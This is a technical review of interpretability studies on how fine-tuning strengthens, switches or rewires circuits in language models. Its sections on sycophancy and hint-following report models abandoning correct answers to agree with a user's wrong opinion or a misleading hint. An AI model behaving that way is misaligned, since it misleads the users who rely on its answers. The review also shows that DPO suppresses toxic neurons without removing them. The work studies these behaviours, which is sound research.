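Prakash and colleagues searched from scratch for circuits in the two arithmetic models, and each circuit they found had 175 heads. The table compares Goat-7B's circuit with Llama-7B's. The figures in brackets are for the heads whose function the masks confirmed.

| Group | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Fetchers | 40 (40) | 68 (56) | 27 |
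| Position Transmitters | 7 (5) | 28 (15) | 6 |
| Position Detectors | 20 (14) | 40 (18) | 16 |
| Structure Readers | 5 (none) | 39 (none) | 5 |

Prakash and colleagues describe the larger circuit as approximately a superset of the smaller one. This description is loose, since 18 of the original 72 heads dropped out of their groups and 121 were added. They argue that the added heads perform the same functions as the old ones, so the method is unchanged.

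Some of this growth may come from how the researchers searched for the circuits. Before pruning, they kept 90 heads for Llama-7B and 200 for each arithmetic model. Llama-7B's circuit was also incomplete. With all the Value Fetchers removed, the full model still solved 19% of the puzzles, while the circuit solved none. With the Position Transmitters removed, the full model solved 23% and the circuit 2%. Llama-7B therefore has other heads that can help with the task, at least as backups, and a larger initial selection might have included them.

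The most useful evidence comes from a test in the opposite direction. Prakash and colleagues took the untuned Llama-7B, ablated everything except the 175 heads identified in Goat-7B, and got 77% without changing any weights. That is better than the full Llama-7B and close to Goat-7B's 82%. Many of the heads that fine-tuning seems to have added must therefore have been useful for the task before fine-tuning.

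The same test raises a difficulty for the strengthening view. Llama-7B gained 11 points just from having the heads outside Goat-7B's circuit removed, and the researchers suspect that some of those heads work against the right answer. Arithmetic training may have helped partly by reducing this interference, which would neither require a new circuit nor strengthen an existing one. The size of the effect is uncertain, because FLoat-7B's circuit reached only 69% in Llama-7B.

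It's less clear that all the added heads do the old jobs. Masking confirmed a function for 59 of the 72 heads in Llama-7B but for only 89 of the 175 in Goat-7B. Masking can miss a redundant head, so an unconfirmed head may still do the job of its group. The published lists also classify five heads as Value Fetchers in Llama-7B but as Position Transmitters in Goat-7B. Their function has changed if they now carry positions, but masking confirmed this for only about half of Goat-7B's Position Transmitters, and the lists don't identify which ones. Only one of the five heads changed groups in FLoat-7B.

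The evidence that fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit in Goat-7B is good if strengthening only requires the model to keep using the same method. It is mixed if the individual heads must also stay the same, because the original 72 heads improved but couldn't produce the full gain.

### A circuit followed through training

Prakash and colleagues compared finished models and left changes during training to later work. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, tracked a circuit during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 examples of the puzzle about Mary and John for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data) and searched for the circuit again at several points. They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. This difference averaged 3.55 before fine-tuning.

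| Epochs | Full model | Circuit found at that point | Contribution of parts outside the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

Chhabra and colleagues calculated the last column by running the original GPT-2 circuit in the tuned model and subtracting its score from the new circuit's. Parts outside the original circuit contributed about a fifth of the effect after three epochs but less than 2% after 100, even though the circuit had grown. Nearly all the later growth in the effect therefore went through heads that had been in the circuit from the start.

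Three kinds of change contributed. First, the existing heads became more effective. For example, head 9 in layer 9, which copies the right name, attended much less to the repeated name after fine-tuning and had a larger direct effect on the answer. Second, other heads joined the circuit and duplicated roles it already had. Third, some backup heads, which could already copy names in reserve, became active all the time. The direct contribution of one such head rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

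Fine-tuning also strengthened heads that lower the logit of the right name, even in long runs. This was less expected, because these heads should have weakened if training strengthened only what helps. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that the heads have some hidden use, since other work connects them with how a model repairs itself after an ablation. Another possibility is that training strengthened the whole circuit, including the heads that oppose the right answer.

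The main weakness of this study is that GPT-2 had almost nothing left to learn. A logit difference of 3.55 already makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one, and a difference of 26.83 makes it more than 400 billion times as likely. Nearly all of the growth in the table comes from greater confidence in answers that were already right, rather than from learning to answer more questions. Chhabra and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-2 had to name a year later than a given one, but the untuned model also had a known circuit for that task.

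They also looked at versions of GPT-2 that others had tuned on general data. The score on the name puzzle was 5.39 after instruction tuning, 4.5 after training on mathematical papers and 3.46 after training on Wikipedia text. Unrelated training can therefore strengthen a circuit, as in the box puzzles, but it doesn't always.

### Training on wrong answers

Chhabra and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on examples with deliberate errors. In one set, every sentence ended with the repeated name, as in "John gave the drink to John." Within five epochs, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06. The heads that had copied Mary's name now copied John's, and the heads that had lowered the logit for Mary's name now lowered the logit for John's. Ablating the heads that normally shift attention away from John no longer had a significant effect.

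In another dataset, each sentence ended with a random name that was not in the prompt. After three epochs, "Mary" was still the model's top answer, but only narrowly, with a logit of 21.70 against 21.40 for "Elizabeth". The copying heads could no longer copy the right name, and the heads that had steered attention away from John now steered it away from both names in the prompt.

Chhabra and colleagues stress that the damage was local. It was mostly in heads in the original circuit, and they saw no new mechanism that suppressed the right answer. This supports the idea that fine-tuning works with existing parts, but not the stronger claim that those parts keep their functions. A head that used to promote the right name and now promotes the wrong one has changed its function in any ordinary sense. What happens to a circuit evidently depends on the behavior that training rewards. The heads performed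 their original functions more strongly after training on correct examples, but several took on opposite functions after training on wrong ones.

The researchers then retrained the damaged models on the correct examples. The copying heads copied the right name again, more strongly than in the original GPT-2, and the new circuits resembled the old one and had faithfulness of 95% and 96%. Chhabra and colleagues call this neuroplasticity. The recovery may mean that the old circuit had survived in some form, as in the experiments by Jain and colleagues where a lost ability quickly came back. But the retraining used the same data that had strengthened the circuit in an undamaged model, so the model may simply have learned the task again with the same heads. To tell which happened, one would need to know how long a similar model that never had the circuit takes to learn the task.

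### Evidence from instruction-tuned models

The experiments with GPT-2 use a small model and artificial data. Two papers from 2026 look at behaviour that matters in actual chat models.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied why a model gives up a correct answer when the user states a wrong one. They used science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly on its own but got wrong after a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They then copied the output of one head at a time from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured

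$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit of the model's original answer minus the logit of the user's answer. A value of 0 means that the head made no difference, and 1 means that patching it undid the whole effect of the opinion.

Some attention heads in the first half of the network carry the user's opinion, and later heads retrieve the answer, whether or not the user has stated an opinion. Replacing the output of four of the early heads cut the rate of sycophantic answers on these questions from 100% to 13.5%.

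The researchers repeated the patching on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same in both models, as were nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads. The opinion heads had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the instruction-tuned model, while the retrieval heads had 0.117 and 0.118. Instruction tuning seems to have more than doubled the effect of the opinion heads, which developers would rather have weakened, and barely changed that of the retrieval heads.

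The doubling may partly reflect how Chen and colleagues chose the ten heads. They picked the heads that were strongest in the tuned model, which favours that model in the comparison. Across all the early heads, effects were only about a third larger in the tuned model than in the base model. The retrieval heads provide a partial check on this bias, because the researchers chose them in the same way and found no increase. The tuned model also received its questions in a chat format, while the base model, which has no chat format, received plain text. A chat format marks the wrong answer as something a user has said, and that alone might make the opinion heads more active. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

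In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) studied a different conflict, in which the prompt contradicts a fact that the model has memorised. They call following the prompt in this case context grounding. They trained nine versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. They trained five with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, three with SFT, and one with DPO.

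The starting model followed the prompt in 55.8% of the cases where it clearly chose one source or the other. SFT on conflicting examples raised this to 62.0% and DPO to 64.6%. On questions like those in its training data, DPO raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%. The GRPO versions gained little. Gupta and Gupta ablated each of the model's 336 heads, one at a time, in six of the nine versions. In each of the six, at least seven of the eight most important heads were the same as in the starting model. On a task that tests memory alone, none of the top eight matched.

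This overlap was just as high in the GRPO versions, which had barely improved, so it shows that the heads survived training but not that they produced the gains. For that, Gupta and Gupta needed an intervention. Before any training, they averaged the residual stream at the last token over the cases where the model followed the prompt, did the same for the cases where it followed its memory, and took the difference:

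$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{prompt}} - \bar{h}_{\text{memory}}$$

If training mainly strengthens what this direction $d$ represents, adding a multiple of $d$ to the starting model's activations should imitate training. On 137 test questions, the starting model gave the prompt's answer 46.7% of the time and the DPO model 75.9%. Adding the direction raised the starting model's rate to 56.9%, a gain 35% as large as DPO's, without noticeable damage to its other abilities. Random directions of the same size had no such effect.

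Gupta and Gupta also subtracted the direction from the trained models. The rate fell to 42.5% in the DPO model and 26.7% in the model trained on conflicts, compared with about 70% and 67% when they subtracted a random direction. They interpret this as suppression of the gains, but both rates are below the starting model's 46.7%, so the subtraction removed more than training had added. The result shows that following the prompt depends on this direction in the trained models too, but not that the improvement in particular does. Adding the direction is a cleaner test, and it leaves about two thirds of the DPO gain unexplained. Some shortfall was to be expected, since a single fixed direction is a crude substitute for training.

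In this paper, "pre-existing" means present in the starting checkpoint, which Alibaba had already instruction-tuned. Gupta and Gupta say they make no claim about the raw pretrained model. If instruction tuning built the heads and the direction, the later training would still appear to reuse existing components. The result is therefore evidence about adding one fine-tuning stage to another. The opinion heads are better evidence about pretraining because that comparison includes the base model.

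The weak GRPO results show that training doesn't necessarily strengthen a usable circuit. One version of GRPO rewarded exactly the right behaviour, giving the prompt's answer when it contradicted memory, and still gained less than one point. Gupta and Gupta found that for about 61% of the training questions, all the sampled answers received the same reward, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce on those questions. A short round of SFT beforehand made the prompt's answer appear in more samples, but it barely changed that percentage, and GRPO then added only 0.1 points.

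Researchers have found broader internal changes in other RL experiments. Zhang and colleagues compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters on mathematical problems. In one set of comparisons on school-level problems, activation intensity (the average absolute edge score) rose by 13% in a DeepSeek model after GRPO and by 20% in a Mistral model after PPO, another RL method. It barely changed in a Qwen model after DPO.

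The higher intensity is consistent with strengthening, but the increase was uneven across edges. Zhang and colleagues also report kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme edges dominate. If RL had multiplied every edge's score by the same factor, kurtosis would have stayed the same. It fell from 402 to 249 in the DeepSeek model and from 316 to 218 in the Mistral model, so the weaker edges' scores rose relative to those of the strongest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that RL activates underused circuits, which resembles the added heads in the box puzzles more than simple amplification of the main path.

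These edge scores are weaker evidence than the head-level experiments, because each score is the edge's signal multiplied by a gradient and can rise even if the signal doesn't. The gradient comes from each model's uncertainty about text it wrote itself, so a change in confidence or writing style could also change the scores. The "before" models had also all been through instruction tuning or SFT.

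### Were these tasks too easy?

Wang, Hu and colleagues object that some of the evidence comes from tasks the model had almost mastered. They are right about the GPT-2 experiments. Those experiments show what happens to a circuit when training continues long after the model has solved the task, so they can't show how a model acquires an ability.

The box puzzles are better evidence, because they left Llama-7B plenty of room to improve. But the model already had a circuit for them before fine-tuning. The view that fine-tuning strengthens circuits explains little about tasks on which the base model does no better than chance, since there may be nothing to strengthen. Prakash and colleagues suggest that researchers can study a tuned model to learn how the base model does tasks it does poorly. That assumes the two models share a method even when the base model is weak, which their experiments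 did not test.

Context grounding offers the best reply in terms of the size of the gain. With DPO, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model went from following the prompt 36% of the time to 96%, and its eight most important heads stayed the same. The low starting score reflects which answer the model prefers more than its ability. When Gupta and Gupta sampled eight answers per question from the smaller Qwen model before training, at least one contained the prompt's answer for 97.8% of the test questions. The model could already find the answer in the prompt, and DPO made it do so consistently.

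## The view that fine-tuning switches existing circuits on or off

The context-grounding results also fit the switching view. One existing circuit finds the answer in the prompt, and another recalls it from memory. DPO may have left both circuits unchanged and only changed when each one runs, and so which one decides the answer.

To see how this differs from strengthening, suppose that one head copies a name whenever an earlier head has marked it. Strengthening the copying head would make the same mark add more to the name's logit. Switching the head on would leave that amount unchanged, but the mark would now appear on prompts where it used to be missing. Either way, the copying head would have a larger effect, so researchers can't distinguish the two just by measuring that effect before and after training. They need to know whether the change is in the circuit itself or in the signals that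 reach it.

### A thin wrapper around an old ability

Jain and colleagues developed an early version of this view using small models whose abilities they controlled. They built some with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count how often a letter occurs in a string, using the letter "a" in 99.9% of the counting examples, and then fine-tuned it to count "b".

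In many of the fine-tuning strings, "b" occurred exactly once more than "a", so the model could take the shortcut of counting "a" as before and adding one. The tuned model did well on strings with this pattern and badly on others, which suggests that it took the shortcut. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper.

They then searched the tuned model for the neurons whose removal most improved its counting of "a". If fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and made the model worse at the new task. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one layer's activations, could also recover the number of "a"s from the tuned model. Apparently, the old circuit was still running, and fine-tuning had changed how the model used its result.

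Retraining on the old task gave a less clear result. A comparison model, which had learned to count "b" in pretraining, needed 4,500 steps and the larger of two learning rates to learn to count "a" with perfect accuracy. Models that had counted "a" in pretraining got there in 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had also included plenty of examples with "b", and in about 3,000 steps without those examples. The pruning results were striking in this last setting, but the old ability shortened training by only about a third.

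Jain and colleagues also used models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists and then trained them to write twists again. After the fine-tuning, two of the models wrote twists in only 12% of their stories, the same rate as a control model that had seen none in pretraining. After 300 steps of retraining, their rates were 69% and 81%, compared with 44% for the control, so something useful for writing twists had survived the fine-tuning.

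The researchers designed the counting data so that an old ability almost solves the new task, and the experiments show what training does in that case. When they left out the shortcut and used a larger learning rate, attention patterns in the Tracr models did change. Whether fine-tuning produces a wrapper therefore depends on the data and the learning rate.

### How DPO bypassed toxic neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, asked what happens to toxic language when developers train a model with DPO. They used GPT-2 medium and looked at single neurons in its MLP layers. Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, which determines how strongly it responds to the incoming vector $x$, and a value $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to that response:

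$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values near zero.

Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and looked for neurons whose values point in the same direction as the probe. Some of these neurons promote swear words and others insults. Subtracting the value of one such neuron from the last layer lowered an automated toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text.

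They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and the score fell to 0.208. The model's weights hardly changed, including the toxic neurons' keys and values, but those neurons now activated less. Tiny changes to many earlier neurons added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the region where the toxic neurons activate.

Most of those earlier neurons were inactive on the toxic prompts, but they could still contribute to the offset because an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation rather than zero. A change to its value vector therefore reaches the residual stream with the sign reversed. Lee and colleagues found that most of the value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset they helped produce.

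To reverse the training, the researchers multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458. This shows that DPO did not remove the model's ability to produce toxic text. It is weaker evidence that DPO lowered toxicity by reducing these neurons' responses. In the formula above, multiplying a key by ten makes every positive response about ten times as large, without changing which inputs produce one. The test may therefore have activated the neurons more strongly than the original model did. Restoring their responses to the original level would show how much of the drop in toxicity was due to the change in those responses.

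Both studies found that an old ability was still present after the training that hid it. The wrapper was in a few neurons, though, while DPO's changes were spread across the whole network. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO's changes are spread out because DPO, unlike ordinary SFT, penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, but they did not test this.

### Why models follow hints to a wrong answer

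Gupta and colleagues make the most detailed case for switching in modern chat models, using multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. The four main kinds of hint were a suggestion from the user, a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and a worked example with the wrong label.

To find the heads responsible, Gupta and colleagues reset each head's output at the last token to its value without the hint. They then reset the eight most effective heads together, which undid 69% of the changed answers in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 92% in Llama-3.1-8B, although a fifth of the Llama cases had also been used to select the heads. Resetting random sets of eight heads undid at most 8%. In two of these models, they also chose heads using three kinds of hint and tested them on the fourth, where resetting them undid 60%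 to 98% of the changes. The different biases therefore share much of their circuit. In the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, resetting eight heads undid only 44%, so the effect is more spread out there.

Base models also follow hints when given the questions as plain text. The table shows how often four models changed to the hinted answer on questions that both the base and tuned versions answered correctly without a hint.

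| Model | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Base, chat format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 14% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

After tuning, Llama and Gemma followed hints less in plain text, although tests in chat format alone would suggest that tuning had taught them to follow hints. The chat figures are less reliable because they cover only 31 to 51 questions for Llama, Gemma and OLMo.

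The weight-copying experiment described earlier supports the idea that tuning left the heads much as they were. A tuned Tulu model followed hints on 80% of the test questions with its own weights, and on 81% to 82% when some of its heads or a whole attention layer had the base model's query and output weights. Copying in the other direction suggests that some of the change might be in the first two MLP layers, which come long before the hint-following heads. With the tuned model's versions of those two layers, the Llama base model followed hints on 57% of the questions in chat format, up from 21%.

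### What activates the circuit in chat format

Without any fine-tuning, Gupta and colleagues raised the share of questions on which the Llama base model followed hints from 22% to 69%. They did this by putting eight turns of unrelated dialogue before each question and giving the model the result in chat format. On a larger set of questions, they reset six heads that they had identified in the instruction-tuned model, and this reversed 53% of the answer changes caused by the dialogue. Resetting random sets of six heads reversed 2% on average. The base model therefore already had heads that could make it follow hints, and the right context was enough to activate them.

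The labels that mark who is speaking seem to affect whether the base model follows hints. The researchers gave it the same eight exchanges with and without user and assistant labels. Of the 41 questions that it could answer correctly with either version, it followed the hints on 19 with the labels and on none without them. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and the effect was weaker in a replication with the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

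A little fine-tuning has a similar result. The researchers trained the Llama base model with LoRA on about 200 general assistant examples without hints. In chat format, the tuned models followed hints on 86% to 94% of the test questions, compared with 80% for Tulu's SFT model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. The eight heads from Llama's instruction-tuned version undid 54% to 73% of the changed answers. Training on 200 coding examples raised hint-following nearly as much, but the same heads undid only 37% to 58% of the changed answers, so other parts of the model must have contributed more.

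Fine-tuning would have difficulty building a new hint-following circuit in 50 steps on data without hints. But the base model answered only 3% of the questions correctly in chat format, so the training must have taught it to answer questions in that format. It probably learned to treat a chat prompt as a question, which activated its existing question-answering circuits, including the one for following hints. If so, fine-tuning switched on question answering as a whole rather than the hint-following circuit separately.

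The change can be as simple as adding one vector. Gupta and colleagues averaged the difference between the layer-12 activations of Tulu's SFT model and those of the base model, using only prompts without hints. Adding this vector to the base model made it follow hints on 87% of the test questions, compared with 78% for the SFT model. A random vector of similar size had no effect.

### What reinforcement learning changed

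However, the last stage of training, RL, usually increased the effect of hints. In 12 of 13 comparisons, hints raised the probability of the wrong answer more in the RL model than in the DPO model it was trained from, and 11 of these differences were statistically significant. The exception was Tulu's 70-billion-parameter model, in which RL changed the weights 1/45 as much as in the 8-billion-parameter version.

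The attention swap described earlier helps locate the change. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, swapping the attention patterns of six layers between the DPO and RL models moved each model's response to suggested answers 61% to 73% of the way to the other model's. For other kinds of hint, the swap closed 48% to 78% of the difference in three of the four cases tested. In the fourth, there was no clear difference to explain.

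These six layers lie just below the heads that attend to the hinted option. RL therefore seems to have changed the signals that reach the circuit more than the circuit itself, as the switching view predicts. However, the circuit was already active after DPO, so RL increased its effect rather than switching it on. That increase would also count as strengthening under the broader definition.

Gupta and colleagues set pass or fail rules for many of their tests in advance, in a project log without outside timestamps. They report thirteen rules that the results did not meet. Besides the first set of controls for the attention swap, these are the ones that bear most directly on how the circuit works:

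| What the rule required | What happened |
|---|---|
| For other kinds of hint, swaps in random layers move less than 30% of the difference between the DPO and RL models | One random set in Tulu moved 47% |
| Scaling attention to the hint, so that the heads reading it match the other model's, moves at least 60% in all four cases | One Tulu case reached 51% |
| Scaling attention in those heads alone moves at least 60% | It moved 36% and 37% in OLMo and nothing in Tulu |
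| Swapping only the information that heads copy moves less than 30% | It moved 38% and 33% in Tulu |
| In the base models, paying more attention to the hint in the six layers increases its effect at every step | In OLMo the effect fell slightly at the last step |

The failures don't undermine the main swap result, since a second set of random layers had little effect. But they count against the simple explanation that RL makes a few heads attend more strongly to the hint. In Tulu, changing how strongly those heads attended to the hint had no effect, and part of the difference was in what heads copy rather than where they attend.

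The circuit also matters less outside multiple-choice questions. When the models answered in their own words, resetting the circuit's heads undid about 16% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2B and 7% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, resetting random heads undid almost as many.

### Instruction vectors as selectors

If a model switches between circuits, some signal inside it has to select one. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked for this signal in the base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo-2. They used pairs of instructions that call for different answers to the same question. For example, one instruction might ask for the comparative of "big" and the other for its opposite.

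Bigoulaeva and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token of the instruction into a run given only the question and a filler token. This made the right answer rank higher, so the model had summarised the instruction before it processed the question. They call these summaries instruction vectors. Copying them at two layers at once often helped more than the sum of the effects of copying them at each layer alone.

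The base model formed instruction vectors too. A linear probe on the vectors identified the model's task, out of eight, with more than 98% accuracy both before and after tuning.

To see how the smaller, 1-billion-parameter models use the vectors, Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced the paths from the end of the instruction to the answer. They followed each head to the token it attended to most and kept the paths that promoted the right answer. For most of the tasks they compared, the paths used nearly the same heads in the earliest layers but different heads in later layers. They infer that the model first uses a general circuit to form an instruction vector, which then selects a circuit for the task.

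They also claim that the base model can form these vectors but that only instruction tuning lets the vectors select circuits. If so, instruction tuning adds a new switch to task circuits that already exist. The claim that fine-tuning gives no part of the model a new function would then be wrong, even in the looser sense, because the base model as a whole could not select circuits this way.

The evidence for that last step is thin. Path tracing shows which heads are active along a route, but it doesn't intervene on the model to test whether the answer depends on them. The pattern of shared early heads and different later ones doesn't distinguish the base model from the tuned ones either. In the task of naming opposites, however, the most effective combinations of layers usually involved the first two layers in the base model and one of the last two in the tuned models. Copying instruction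 vectors between the base and tuned models would be a better test. If the tuned model could use the base model's vectors to pick the right circuit, tuning must have changed the layers that read the vectors.

### Splitting an update into two parts

The vector that made Llama follow hints was the same for every question. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that most fine-tuning works through changes like this, which are the same for every input. In the paper's terms, the base model holds an ability as a potential, and fine-tuning only has to push the model into a state where it uses that ability. The paper also uses this idea to explain why random changes to a model's weights sometimes make it better at a task.

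LoRA adds a matrix $\Delta W = BA$ to a weight matrix. For an input $x$, let $z(x)$ be the vector that enters this matrix at the last token, and let $\mu$ be the average of $z(x)$ over many inputs. What LoRA adds to the output then splits into two parts:

$$\Delta W z(x) = \underbrace{\Delta W \mu}_{\text{shared}} + \underbrace{\Delta W\,(z(x) - \mu)}_{\text{input-specific}}$$

The shared part is one fixed vector for each weight matrix. The input-specific part varies between inputs and averages to zero.

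Gröger and colleagues trained LoRAs for 26 tasks and behaviours on 18 models. On 17 question-answering and classification tasks, LoRA moved the hidden states in nearly the same direction for every input. Their average cosine similarity to the shared direction was 0.91, where 1 means exactly the same direction. This is not much higher than the 0.84 for LoRAs with random weights. The vectors inside a language model have a lot in common, so almost any update will move them in a similar direction.

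The researchers therefore ran the tuned models with only one part of the update at a time and measured how much of the improvement remained. The study's other nine behaviours were four traits (such as answering in a given language), three transformations (such as repeating the last word of the input) and two maps. One map replaced the first letter of a word according to a secret cipher, and the other used an arbitrary table of words.

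| | Shared part only | Shared part removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Maps | 74% | 26% |

On the 17 tasks, the shared part alone was enough for most of the gain, but the models also kept much of the gain without it. Two other ways of removing the shared part left 84% and 75% of the gain. The percentages with and without the shared part can add up to more than 100 because accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first, and either the shared part or the rest may be enough to rank the right answer first. The models depended much more on the shared part for the traits and maps.

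On six tasks, the models kept 83% of the gain when LoRA was active only while they read the input, but 12% when it was active only while they wrote the answer. This fits the idea that the update puts the model into a certain state before it starts to answer. With the shared part alone, the three models without instruction tuning kept 85% of their gain on the 17 tasks, so earlier fine-tuning doesn't explain the result.

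If a constant change is enough, it should be possible to learn one directly. Gröger and colleagues trained a "shift adapter", which adds the same vector $b_\ell$ to the residual stream after each layer $\ell$ for every input and token, while all the original weights stay frozen. Averaged over the 17 tasks and 18 models, accuracy was 74.6% with the shift adapter, 74.5% with LoRA, and 62.0% with neither. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the shift adapter has about 43,000 trainable parameters and LoRA has 9.2 million.

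### Does a constant vector show that the ability was already there?

Gröger and colleagues infer from these results that the base model already had the abilities. They argue that a shift adapter does the same thing to every input, so the frozen base model must compute everything that makes one answer differ from another. This is true, but it doesn't show that the base model already had a circuit for the task.

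A constant vector can have a different effect on each input, as Gröger and colleagues themselves point out. If $G$ stands for the later layers and $h(x)$ for the residual stream where the adapter acts, the effect of adding a small vector $b$ is approximately

$$G(h(x) + b) - G(h(x)) \approx J_G(h(x))\, b$$

where $J_G(h(x))$ describes how sensitive the later layers are to small changes at that point. Because this sensitivity depends on $x$, the same push can change one answer a lot and another hardly at all. The push can also change which tokens later heads attend to. The frozen heads might then pass information along a route that the base model never used for the task. A shift adapter rules out new weights inside the heads, but not a new combination of old heads.

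The cipher and the table are a more direct problem. The models could not have learned these arbitrary rules in pretraining, yet a shift adapter trained on them did as well as LoRA. Vectors that are the same for every input can therefore carry new information. They have ample capacity for it, because a rule that assigns a letter to each of the 26 letters takes at most 123 bits to specify. Gröger and colleagues respond that fine-tuning adds the table while the base model supplies the ability to use one. That distinction is reasonable, but it implies that a shift adapter's success doesn't by itself show whether the model already knew how to do the task.

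They also propose testing whether the adapter works on inputs it never saw in training. If it works only on the training examples, they count the result as memorisation. The test's outcome depends heavily on what counts as a new input, because an adapter that has stored the cipher will work on any new word whose first letter it has seen, even though the rule is new to the model.

Better evidence comes from OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. If shift adapters only bring out existing abilities, they should fail on a model that has not yet learned enough. Gröger and colleagues tried to make early checkpoints write in 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai. A shift adapter succeeded with only 7 or 8 scripts after 9 billion tokens of pretraining, but with 38 to 41 after 105 billion. For this behaviour at least, a shift adapter seems to need something the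 model learns in pretraining.

However, LoRA already succeeded with 40 to 42 scripts at 9 billion tokens, and its shared part alone produced none of them. LoRA must have given that early model something that a constant push could not bring out, which is hard to describe as switching on an existing circuit.

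## The view that fine-tuning rewires circuits or builds new ones

Most of the evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing circuits comes from tasks the model could already do, which required few new circuits. Researchers can see fine-tuning build new circuits only if they start with a task the model gets wrong.

The rewiring view requires only that fine-tuning change the connections between a model's parts. A stricter version also requires that some parts take on functions that no part of the base model had.

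### Arithmetic that the base model gets wrong

Wang and colleagues, who raised the objection about easy tasks, fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, an open 24-layer research model, on five kinds of arithmetic. Each dataset had 2,000 to 5,000 problems. They trained on four fifths of the problems and used the rest to measure accuracy and find circuits. The table shows the model's accuracy before and after training with LoRA at rank 32.

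| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 46.9% | 97.4% |
| Addition and subtraction up to 500 | 9.9% | 69.7% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 96.3% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 92.8% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 98.6% |

They searched for the circuit before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it. In the three tasks they describe in most detail, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. As accuracy improved, fewer parts entered or left the circuit at each step.

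Most of the edges added to or removed from the circuit were in the middle layers, and most of the added nodes were in the middle and later layers. The first layers barely changed. The model may have kept reading numbers as before and changed how it used them, but Wang and colleagues didn't test what the individual parts compute.

The pattern was the same when they trained all the weights and when they used two alternatives to LoRA. One of these, IA3, only multiplies existing signals by learned factors, yet it also changed edges more than nodes. Some of the edge changes may therefore come from making existing signals stronger or weaker. But scaling parts of a head's keys can also redirect its attention, so this doesn't rule out rewiring.

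The researchers repeated the addition and subtraction experiment with GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. Edges again changed more than nodes, and the change rates were highest in OPT-6.7B, the largest of the three models. For the other four tasks, they reported results only for Pythia.

### What a faithful circuit means in a model that fails

Before fine-tuning, the circuits had a faithfulness above 80% on most tasks, and 78% on addition and subtraction up to 100. A circuit can score high by reproducing the model's mistakes, so the model can have a faithful circuit for continuing number sequences even though it continues only 16% of them correctly.

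For addition and subtraction, Wang and colleagues made the corrupted prompts by swapping plus and minus, which favours parts of the model that respond to the sign. A model that expects sums to be larger than differences would have such parts even if it couldn't add. The circuit found before fine-tuning might therefore produce a plausible guess, while the one found afterward produces the sum. A large difference between these circuits would show that the model now does something else, which was already clear from its accuracy, but not that fine-tuning had changed the connections of an existing addition circuit.

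Wang and colleagues also altered between 10% and 90% of the problems, for example by changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15, and searched for the circuit again. The pretrained model's circuits stayed much more alike than those of a network with random weights. The pretrained model therefore responds to these problems systematically, but a random network is a weak baseline, and the model may not be doing arithmetic.

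Comparing circuits only on problems that the base model gets right would be more informative. The base model solves nearly half of the additions and subtractions up to 100, so there are enough such problems. One could also run the base model's circuit in the tuned model, as Prakash and colleagues did with the box puzzles. Wang and colleagues report neither test.

### Giving more capacity to the layers that change

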